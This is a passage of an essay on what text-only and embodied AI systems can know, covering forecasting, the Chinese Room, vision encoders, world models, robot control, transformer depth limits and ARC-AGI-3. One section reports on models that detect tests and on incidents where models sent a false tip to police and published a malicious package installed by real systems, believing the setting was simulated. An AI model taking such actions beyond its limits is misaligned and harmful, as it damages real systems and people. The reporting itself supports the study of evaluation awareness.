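Bots may also borrow other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people with exceptional forecasting records, though their forecasts were last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly combine prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A system that copied those prices would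 still have current information about the world, but traders would have done most of the interpreting.

A harder test would be to forecast how one event would change the chance of another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. This is partly a question about cause and effect. A recession might make both events more likely, in which case the victory would be a sign of a coming crash without causing it, just as the indicator light was a sign of warmth.

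### Real or a test?

When a model can act through text, it matters whether the text comes from a real situation. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reported that Anthropic's models had sent the false murder tip to police, and filed visa forms, during tests. If a simulation gave a system exactly the same inputs as the real situation would, neither the system nor a person in its position could tell them apart. Actual simulations are less perfect, so researchers can measure how well models recognise them.

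Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and averaged its answers. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main companies scored higher than its predecessors.

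Some of this may reflect writing style. Every model rated the genuine transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model wrote a genuine transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers partly corrected for this. Their method also asks a model whether someone else's transcript is a test, which is easier than raising the question unprompted in the middle of a task.

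An accident in 2026 showed how large that difference can be. Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a fictional company's computers as an exercise, and had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. A setup mistake had given the model access, and it published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. 15 real systems installed the package. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model took the 2026 date as proof that the setting was staged and failed to recognise genuine security certificates. A model whose weights have been frozen for some time can easily find present-day details implausible.

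Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result its actions had produced, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real, had described 72% as part of the simulation, and hadn't addressed the question for the rest. The 79% and 1% figures aren't strictly comparable, because the copies were asked directly. Still, the evidence had reached the model through its text channel, and the same model could interpret it correctly in other circumstances.

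Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When there were stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said it was real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with publishing about as often as before. It abandoned the real registry only when its input included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic said in July that the model believed it was in a simulation, but now thinks it should not have inferred this from what the model wrote.

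Running experiments doesn't guarantee the right answer either. In another of the incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised that its target was real and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic reran that part of the task, the model kept attacking in most runs.

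## Do cameras, microphones and robot bodies remove the limit?

Coscientist used laboratory instruments but received their readings as text. The more obvious way to connect a computer to the world is to give it a camera and a body, which people suggested to Searle almost as soon as he began presenting the Chinese Room.

### The robot reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discusses the robot reply, which imagines a computer inside a robot. The computer receives pictures from a television camera and controls arms and legs, so the robot can walk about, hammer nails and eat. Supporters said this computer would genuinely understand, unlike one that only answers questions.

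Searle answered by moving the room in his story inside the robot. He is still matching Chinese characters, but some of them now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, though nobody has told him so. The robot moves about, and he still has no idea what any character means. He concluded that senses and limbs add nothing to the program's understanding. He also pointed out that his critics had made a concession by asking for causal links with the outside world as well as the right program.

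According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Fodor agreed that the program alone was not enough but thought Searle concluded too much. A man sitting in a robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a program, but other links might be right. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which ones. The entry also describes a case in which someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, then telephones Searle and asks him the same question in English. The robot might say it sees an old friend, while Searle would say he sees the same four walls. If their answers would differ this much, Searle's lack of understanding is poor evidence that the robot lacks it too.

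The man's ignorance matters even less to whether the symbols refer to anything. Luke knew almost nothing about Peano and still referred to him, and externalists would say that a symbol can be about hamburgers because hamburgers cause it, regardless of what the man handling it knows. Searle's answer is more convincing as a point about experience. Harnad, who has long wanted to ground symbols in a robot's senses and movements, accepts that even such a robot might lack the feeling of understanding.

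Nerve impulses seem open to the same objection as the camera's symbols. Light doesn't reach the visual cortex. Cells in the eye turn it into electrical signals, and the pulses that the optic nerve carries to the brain are much like those from the ear. If Searle sat inside the brain and passed on these pulses according to rules, he wouldn't know that they came from an eye. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains can't understand anything, since the chemicals they manipulate are meaningless in themselves.

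Searle argues that brains understand because of their biological causal powers, not because they run a program. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might have the same powers. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing the cells of someone's brain, a few at a time, with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this odd result, but he doesn't say which powers the chips lack, so his argument gives no specific reason to think that signals from a camera are worse than signals from an eye.

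### How a picture gets in among the words

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, added vision to language models with the same kinds of components that DeepSeek uses: a vision encoder and a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors like those for words. They used an encoder that another team had trained and resized its output to 576 vectors per picture. They needed the projector because the encoder and the language model were trained separately, so their coordinates were unrelated.

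The projector starts with random weights. In the first stage of training, the system receives a picture followed by its caption and predicts the caption one token at a time. If it gives "cat" a low probability after a picture of a cat, the training procedure adjusts the projector and leaves the other two networks unchanged. After enough examples, the projector maps pictures of cats to a region of the language model's space from which the model's weights already produce words about cats. In the second stage, the researchers train the system on questions and instructions, many about pictures. Engineers can attach a microphone in much the same way, with an encoder that turns short slices of sound into vectors.

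This takes surprisingly little training. Two models in the study, each with 7 billion weights, learned from a trillion tokens of text, and the researchers then trained each of them on 2.5 million captioned images and about 5 million further examples with pictures. At 576 vectors each, that makes

7.5 million × 576 = 4.3 billion vectors

or about 0.4% of the number of text tokens. The figure leaves out the encoder's own training, which in the standard set-up had used a huge collection of captioned images. A system can't learn to see from 7.5 million pictures unless something else in it has already learned a lot about pictures. But the encoder doesn't need captions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on video without any language and then joined it to a language model. The result set records for a system of its size on several tests of questions about videos.

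Han and colleagues also studied what the language model contributes. They trained sixteen models, each on one kind of text, such as law, food or computer code, and then attached vision to all of them. Models trained on code, mathematics, academic papers, art or food did well on visual questions about counting and spatial layout. In further experiments, a little text describing the visible world helped considerably, but adding more soon stopped helping. Adding text full of reasoning kept improving results until it made up about 75% of the total. Recognising what is in a picture depended more on the encoder and the visual training.

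So a model seems to carry over reasoning it learned from text and to learn much of its perception from pictures. The effects are small, though. Across 30 mixtures of text, the average score on visual questions ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%. The researchers also found that models can use a question's wording to answer it without the picture, so these scores partly measure skill with language.

### Does seeing improve reading?

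Chalmers notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without vision got nearly the same scores on law exams and other standardised tests. If pictures had taught the model something important about the world that text leaves out, one might expect the version with vision to do better. Chalmers suspects that any small advantage came from facts that happened to be in the images and not in the text. Yang and colleagues' paired models, which differed by 2.3 percentage points on questions about the senses, fit this pattern.

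Visual imagery sometimes helps people with mathematics and memory, so the models may be making poor use of what they get from images. The tests are also slightly biased against images, because people write exam questions about things they can put into words. A model could learn a great deal about how cloth folds without scoring any higher on a law exam.

### Chalmers's puzzle

Chalmers expects a powerful text-only model to do about as well with images written out as text as a multimodal model does with image files. Yet it seems natural to say that only the multimodal model might have a sensory concept of red. Such a difference would make sense in people, whose brains process pictures and sentences very differently, but it is odd that a change of file format should matter so much to a machine.

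Chalmers allows three answers: neither text-only nor multimodal models can have sensory concepts, both can, or only multimodal models can, because images and text play different roles in them. Someone who thinks that no computer could be conscious will say that neither kind can have sensory experiences. If so, adding a camera would not produce any, and critics should stop blaming text in particular. If both kinds can have sensory concepts, as Chalmers tentatively thinks, the important distinction is whether a model has received sensory data, even as text. A model that had received only novels would still be limited in this way, but one that received pixel values as digits would not.

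Anyone who says that only the multimodal model can have sensory concepts needs to explain how its inputs play a different role. Today's vision encoders process neighbouring parts of a picture together, whereas a network that receives pixel values as text has to work out which values are neighbours. This greatly affects how much computation is needed, but it is hard to see why it should determine whether a system has a concept of red. A more promising suggestion is that signals become visual partly through how they change when the system moves.

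### What a body might be for

In 2001, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued that seeing consists in mastering how visual input changes as one moves. When you walk towards a door, its outline expands, and when you turn your head to the left, everything slides to the right. On this enactive view, a model that only receives finished photographs doesn't see, however good its encoder is. But a system that steered a camera and received the pixels as digits could in principle master the same changes, so the theory doesn't favour image files over text.

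Such theories would rule out a disembodied thinker only in their strong form, which holds that all thought consists partly of bodily processes or movement. The weak form says this of only some thought, so it allows for a text-only model that understands arithmetic but not dancing. Chalmers cites recent reviews that find the weak form much more plausible. A thinker could also need a body in order to learn. But a dancer who becomes paralysed still understands what a pirouette is, so even if she needed her body to learn this, she doesn't need to move it to understand it now.

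The classic evidence about learning comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in darkness since birth. For three hours a day, each pair went into a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around a central post. The other rode in a small gondola on the opposite side of the post, and a mechanism made the gondola copy the first kitten's movements. Both kittens received much the same visual stimulation, but only the first produced it by walking.

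When the researchers later lowered the kittens towards a surface, the walking kittens stretched out their paws, but the carried kittens didn't do so in the normal way. The researchers also placed the kittens between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one, both under glass. The walking kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the carried kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. Held and Hein concluded that animals need visual feedback from their own movements to develop visually guided behaviour. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the carried kittens behaved normally.

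Critics have objected that these tests measured whether a kitten used its eyes to guide its feet, so a carried kitten might have seen the drop without having learned what to do about it. It may also have paid less attention, since nothing in the drum depended on where it looked. Richard Walk and his colleagues argued from later experiments with kittens that attention could account for what Held and Hein had attributed to self-produced movement. If so, the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that moving about is a very good way to make an animal attend to the right things. Neither this conclusion nor Held and Hein's implies that a creature must have a body to know how objects are arranged.

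### World models and a million hours of video

LeCun's comparison between a child's vision and a language model's text led him to build systems that learn mainly by watching. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI) in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI is working on "world models", a term with several meanings. In ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs also builds world models, writes about learning the statistical structure of space and time. Some developers mainly want world models to generate scenes for video games.

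LeCun told an audience in Paris that trying to learn about the physical world by predicting the next frame of a video pixel by pixel, as language models predict words, fails because too much of a video is unpredictable. If a camera pans across a room, nobody can say exactly what will come into view, so the system produces a blurry average, The Next Web reported. For example, suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or bright (200), and the penalty is the square of the error. Guessing 200 gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 40,000 the other half, for an average of 20,000. Guessing 100 always gives a penalty of 10,000, so the system does best by predicting grey, even though the pixel will be either black or bright.

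V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues developed at Meta, avoids this by predicting vectors instead of pixels. During training, parts of a video are hidden, and an encoder turns the visible parts into vectors. A second network uses these to estimate the vectors for the hidden parts. Its estimates are compared with vectors from a copy of the encoder that receives the whole video and changes more slowly. Because the vectors are learned, they can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, and keep predictable ones, such as the path of a moving ball.

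The encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. When researchers used it to predict what people in kitchen videos would do next, its five best guesses included the right action about 40% of the time, a relative improvement of 44% on the previous best system. But like the carried kitten, it had so far never changed its input by acting. Watching alone is sometimes not enough to determine what effects actions have, whether the observer receives video or text.

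Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which included both video and the arms' movements. This predictor estimates how a given arm movement will change the scene's vectors. Someone gives the system a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. The system considers possible movements, picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes a move, and looks again. It could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere, using arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

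The system trained on about 16,000 hours of other video for every hour of robot data. If this is a fair guide, a learner can get most of what it needs from watching, and needs only a little experience of action to use it. That would support LeCun's enthusiasm for video, but weaken the view that a system must learn about objects by handling them. Even the 62 hours of robot data came from other robots, so the predictor learned about action from someone else's records, as a text-only model does. However, the tasks were simple, and people had to supply pictures of the goals.

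### Turning words into movements

Most current robot systems start instead from a model that already processes language and images. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, and produces movements. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes one built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion weights. The researchers froze the DeepSeek model and did not have it generate any text. They passed the vectors it had computed for the pictures and the instruction halfway through its layers to a new network called the action head.

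The action head learned from recordings of robots that performed each task correctly. It begins with random numbers in place of movements and improves them in four steps. For a single movement, suppose that the correct value is 4 millimetres and the random starting value is −2. During training, the network learns to estimate the difference between them, which is 6. When it controls a robot, it adds a quarter of its estimate at each step:

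−2 → −0.5 → 1 → 2.5 → 4

The network does this for all the robot's joints and for a series of moments at once. In one set of tests, it planned 16 movements at a time, and the robot carried out eight before taking new pictures. The calculation took about a fifth of a second.

Only the action head learned from robots, so Yu and colleagues could measure the value of the frozen model's earlier training by swapping in smaller models. On one set of tasks, the large model with 10 demonstrations per task slightly outperformed a model with 2 billion weights that had 50. With a real two-armed robot, the large model plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for the small model. Ten attempts aren't many, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had learned from images as well as text. But the results fit Chalmers's view that the gap between knowing facts and knowing how to act may be fairly small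 in these networks, because a little training can adapt one to the other. He was discussing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that AI lacks the practical know-how that comes with having a body.

The same robots often fail when something changes. The table gives success rates in simulated tests:

| Test | ScaleVLA | Best smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects, familiar surroundings | 98.6% | 99.4% |
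| Moving objects, altered surroundings | 31.2% | 32.4% |
| Unfamiliar kitchens, 100 demonstrations per task | 54.9% | about 46% |
| Two-handed tasks, everything randomised | 24.4% | 22.1% |

The first two rows used the same trained system with no further training. The changed surroundings would hardly matter to a person who could put a bowl in a basket, but the robot failed in two thirds of its attempts. Across all the altered versions of these tabletop tasks, Yu and colleagues report an average success rate of 45.1% for the large model and at most 31.3% for smaller ones, so a better frozen model helps but doesn't solve the problem. The failures may come from the action head, which learned from relatively few demonstrations, and the frozen model may still contain the information the robot needed.

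LeCun's systems have similar trouble. Tech Times reported that May 2026 preprints from his circle showed that current models are brittle. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) gives typical causes, such as new lighting or an object that weighs less than expected, and describes a world model that adjusts to them while it plans.

Chatbots were already starting to handle physical objects in June 2026, when Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that they can't pick up a coffee mug. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots, handled objects and improved through physical feedback while its weights stayed the same. These skills did not come mainly from robot demonstrations. Astra was slow and expensive because it reasoned about each decision. LeCun is still right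 that no robot can do everything around the house that a ten-year-old can.

### What the new equipment adds

A text-only model already has causal access to the world through writers and their instruments. A camera shortens the chain of causes and doesn't depend on anyone deciding that something is worth writing down. A robot arm also lets the system affect the world, but a text-only agent with the right tools can do that too.

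A camera also brings a more specific gain for reference, because it lets a system pick out "that pot" in front of it even if nobody has ever mentioned the pot. Chalmers said a mind with language but no other senses could have this kind of thought only by relying on another speaker. A robot could also pick a coconut out of a pile, which would satisfy one of Harnad's demands. But if externalists are right that a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano, we don't need a robot to explain how it does.

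Sensors add most to structural access, because a picture can preserve the direction a car was facing or the way a knot slipped even if no one wrote it down. The encoder may discard some or all of this information before it reaches the rest of the network. Touch and force sensors add facts that a camera misses, such as a suitcase's weight. The failures in altered surroundings show that a system can receive all the relevant signals and still not learn the relations that matter.

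Cameras, microphones and robot bodies may be necessary for experiential access, but nobody has shown that they are enough. A robot that sorts red blocks from green ones would behave the same way whether or not it experienced red. Some researchers think the missing ingredient is bodily regulation. Tom Ziemke has suggested that emotion and meaning may depend on layers of it, like those that keep an animal warm and fed. Most robot arms that drop a mug risk nothing comparable to the injury a kitten risks when it steps off a ledge.

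## What is out of reach for a network with fixed layers and frozen weights?

Engineers can attach a camera or a robot arm to a language model without changing its number of layers, and its weights normally stay fixed once the system is in use. The new signals are useful only if a network with fixed layers and weights can process them well enough.

### Following five cups

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks made of layers of attention. In a single pass, each layer works only with the results of the layers below it. A transformer with 32 layers can therefore carry out only about 32 rounds of processing in sequence, although each round may involve many calculations in parallel.

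Suppose someone hides a ball under the first of five cups, then swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then 5, then 2, then back to 1. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this shell game as an example of state tracking, which means working out the present state of something from its starting state and a list of changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) gives other examples, such as reasoning about code and navigating. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that working out a chess position from a written list of moves is at least as hard as the five-cup problem. A text-only model needs this ability to keep up with any changing scene it reads about.

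If the network used one layer for each swap, 32 layers would handle 32 swaps. But it can combine swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together move whatever was in position 1 to 5, whatever was in 5 to 3, and whatever was in 3 to 1. One round can compute this result and combine the third and fourth swaps at the same time. A second round then combines the two results. Each further round doubles the number of swaps combined, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024.

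Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can achieve this kind of doubling. Their construction needs about four layers for each doubling, so 32 layers can handle a list of 107 changes and 80 layers about 440,000. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the problem in which each change is one of 60 ways of rearranging five objects. Networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements in one pass. The eight-layer network did as well as the construction guarantees for 32 layers, so the construction's figures aren't upper limits.

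*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that in one pass a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple counting gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, without the number of gates growing too fast. The class includes sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers. It also includes the shell game with two cups, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd. Nobody knows a shortcut like this for five cups. That problem is as hard as any in a second class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer.

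Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ doesn't. If they are right, every transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on some long enough list of swaps, whatever its weights. Nobody had proved the theorists right by June 2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving limits on TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem.

The theorem about TC⁰ also assumes limited precision. For an input of n tokens, each number inside the network can have at most a small multiple of log₂ n bits, and log₂ n is about 20 for a million tokens. That is enough to give every position its own number, but not to store the whole input in a single number. Earlier theorists had shown that transformers with infinite precision could run any program, but real networks don't have infinite precision. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their result rules out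 only exact solutions for long enough inputs. It also doesn't cover models that read their own output, as every chatbot does.

### Writing the steps down

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input. If it writes "3, 5, 2, 1" while following the cups, it needs only the last position and the next swap at each step. Each position it writes also gives it another full pass through its layers. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much chains of different lengths add to what a model can compute. The last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

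| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, with no known example where it helps |
| Proportional to n | Follow any list of swaps, or imitate any machine with a fixed number of states |
| n to some fixed power | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a time of that kind |
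| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can do |

One of the machines in the last row is a universal computer, so a single set of frozen weights could in principle run any program. A transformer can therefore have the universality that Deutsch attributes to people, but only if there is no limit on how much it can write. The proofs also assume that it can look back at everything it has written, that its numbers get slightly more precise as the text grows, and that its attention takes a simplified form. Real models have fixed precision and can take in only a limited amount of text. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

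He and colleagues tested what the written steps contribute. Their small transformers solved every list of up to 128 rearrangements when they wrote down each intermediate result. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, which makes the input longer but carries no result from one pass to the next, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the rate for guessing. They also gave the problem to Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, in ordinary language, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the model got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight, but with filler it never got more than 3%. So the written steps were necessary, but Qwen3-32B often failed even with them.

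Engineers can also change the layers. In Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones, which update a running state at every token. Layers of this kind can follow the cups through a list of any length in one reading. Their fixed-size state makes them worse at recalling details from far back, so the researchers kept some attention layers for that. Another solution is to run the same layers repeatedly, as GLM-5.4 does. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that this is enough for the cups if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input's length. With a fixed number of repetitions, the network could handle longer lists but would still fail on long enough ones.

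### What an encoder discards

Extra steps can't help if the difference that matters never reaches the network. Suppose an image encoder first shrinks each picture by averaging blocks of four pixels. A chequered block with brightness values of 0, 200, 200 and 0 becomes 100, and so does a plain grey block in which all four values are 100. The later layers receive the same number for both, so by the data processing inequality, no training of those layers can recover the difference.

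Encoders can also preserve a difference but make it hard to use. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of photographs that had nearly the same vector in CLIP, then the usual encoder for multimodal models, but clearly different vectors in another encoder, DINOv2. In some pairs, an animal faced in different directions. The researchers wrote questions about 150 pairs and counted a pair as correct only if the answers for both pictures were right. People got 95.7% of the pairs right, GPT-4V got 38.7%, and random guessing would have got 25%.

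That result is now out of date, and even at the time it didn't show a permanent limit. A later layer can magnify a small difference between two vectors, though it can't separate identical ones. Tong and colleagues improved their models by adding features from DINOv2, and developers have since built encoders that process large pictures in pieces at close to full resolution.

Most tokenizers lose less information than their reputation suggests. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". One common tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the network receives only an arbitrary number for each piece, which doesn't show how many r's the piece contains. But each number always stands for the same letters, so no information is lost. A network can learn how "berry" is spelled from texts that spell it out, and models that write the word letter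 by letter before answering usually count correctly.

Some tokenizers discard information. A popular version of Google's 2018 model BERT converted all text to lower case. "Polish" and "polish" became identical, so the network could only infer from context which one the writer meant.

Tools avoid many of these losses. A model can write a one-line program to count the r's in a word, and the program receives letters instead of tokens. It can also have its harness crop and enlarge a small area of a picture before the encoder shrinks it. If enlarging makes each pixel of the chequered block fill a block of its own, the averages are 0, 200, 200 and 0, and the pattern survives. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 could already crop, enlarge and rotate pictures while reasoning. Enlarging works only if the harness still has the original picture and something prompts the model to look more closely, which may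 not happen if the model receives plain grey.

### Learning a game nobody has explained

Even with enough computation and a good encoder, a system with frozen weights will meet things that its training data didn't cover. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how well AI systems cope with this. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 numbers, which stand for 16 colours, and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions a system needs on each level with how many people needed the first time they played. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

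| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first two rows come from Zeng and colleagues, and the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the last row, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100%, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes the 70.3%. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in its context window.

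Newer models did far better on the standard setup, but memory made a large difference even with the same weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that preserves a model's reasoning and another that condenses it. No leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings on.

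Zeng and colleagues went further without changing any weights. Their harness has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. The second figure is slightly inflated, because they reran the games that went badly, allowing more reasoning, and kept the better score. But the earlier low scores were clearly poor evidence of what a network with frozen weights can learn. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without such a harness. ARC Prize reports that it described the games as logical rules in its own shorthand, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

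### What remains after the game

A frozen model loses what it learns during a game unless its harness saves that information. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and reads them when its earlier context is gone. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

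Files like these preserve whatever the model can put into words or code. They may be worse at preserving skills that improve with practice. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still got better from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having done it before. A frozen model with a notebook, by contrast, can read that it has played a game many times, but any improvement has to come from what the notebook contains. The model also has to find the right page and fit it into its input alongside everything else.

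Further training can store a skill in the weights, but it tends to damage what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues trained a model to write its own study material about a passage, then updated its weights on that material. The model answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the updates accumulated, it did worse on earlier passages.

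Systems like these no longer have frozen weights, so although they show how to lift the restriction, they don't show what a frozen network can do. The distinction is less clear for a whole system, because a frozen model with access to a computer can collect examples, train a small second network on them and use that network as a tool.

### Random worlds

Liu (2025), in *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem*, argues that every fixed system must be incomplete, even one that learns. The argument treats a world as a string of 0s and 1s and understanding as compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string g, written K(g), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. Liu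 counts a system S as grounding a world g if

K(g | S) ≪ |g|

Here |g| is the length of the string g, K(g | S) is the length of the shortest program that produces g when given S, and ≪ means "is much less than".

Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in 2ᶜ can be produced by a program more than c bits shorter than the string itself, which means fewer than one in a million for c = 20. Liu concludes that a system with no information about any particular world can ground almost no worlds.

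The counting is correct for worlds picked at random, but ours is much more orderly. Suppose the greenhouse thermometer can show 32 temperatures, one degree apart. If every reading were equally likely whatever came before it, each would take five bits to record. If successive readings never differ by more than one degree, each takes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, once we know the last one. Some events may be truly random, but that doesn't make them unknowable. Telephone numbers follow few patterns, so people look them up.

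Liu's definition also counts every sufficiently orderly world as grounded by every system, even a system that has never received any information about it, which is not what Harnad meant by grounding. This happens because a program can ignore S, so K(g | S) is never much larger than K(g).

Liu then points out that some other world will always look random to a system specialised for one world. That is true, but the same is true of a system that changes, if we count its way of changing as part of the system. Liu also claims that a system can't deduce how to adapt to a new world from its existing code, because the information has to come from outside. This is right too, but a frozen network gets outside information from every input. The models that mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games did so by running the same weights on new observations. In the companion paper that uses Gödel's theorem, Liu objects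 that adding a fixed algorithm to manage the updates only makes a larger fixed system. A model and its harness do form such a system, but it can still take in new information.

The last stage relies on a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any consistent formal system, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. Liu infers that a fixed learner must be blind to regularities in worlds that are too complex for it. But finding a regularity means showing that a string is simpler than it looks, and Chaitin's theorem doesn't prevent that. The digits of π look random, but a short program that prints them shows that they aren't. The theorem does imply that if scientists find no pattern in a very long record, they can't prove from a fixed set of axioms that it has none. Liu is right that no program can find the shortest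 description of every string, but a useful theory doesn't have to be the shortest possible.

People face the same limits. The counting argument depends only on the strings, so it applies to every reader. The results about proof and computation apply to human brains if a computer could in principle do what brains do. Liu calls the making of meaning non-algorithmic, but offers no evidence that people do anything an algorithm couldn't. Liu's argument, if it worked, would leave people and machines in the same position, as would Fodor's claim that any mind with a definite structure is bounded.
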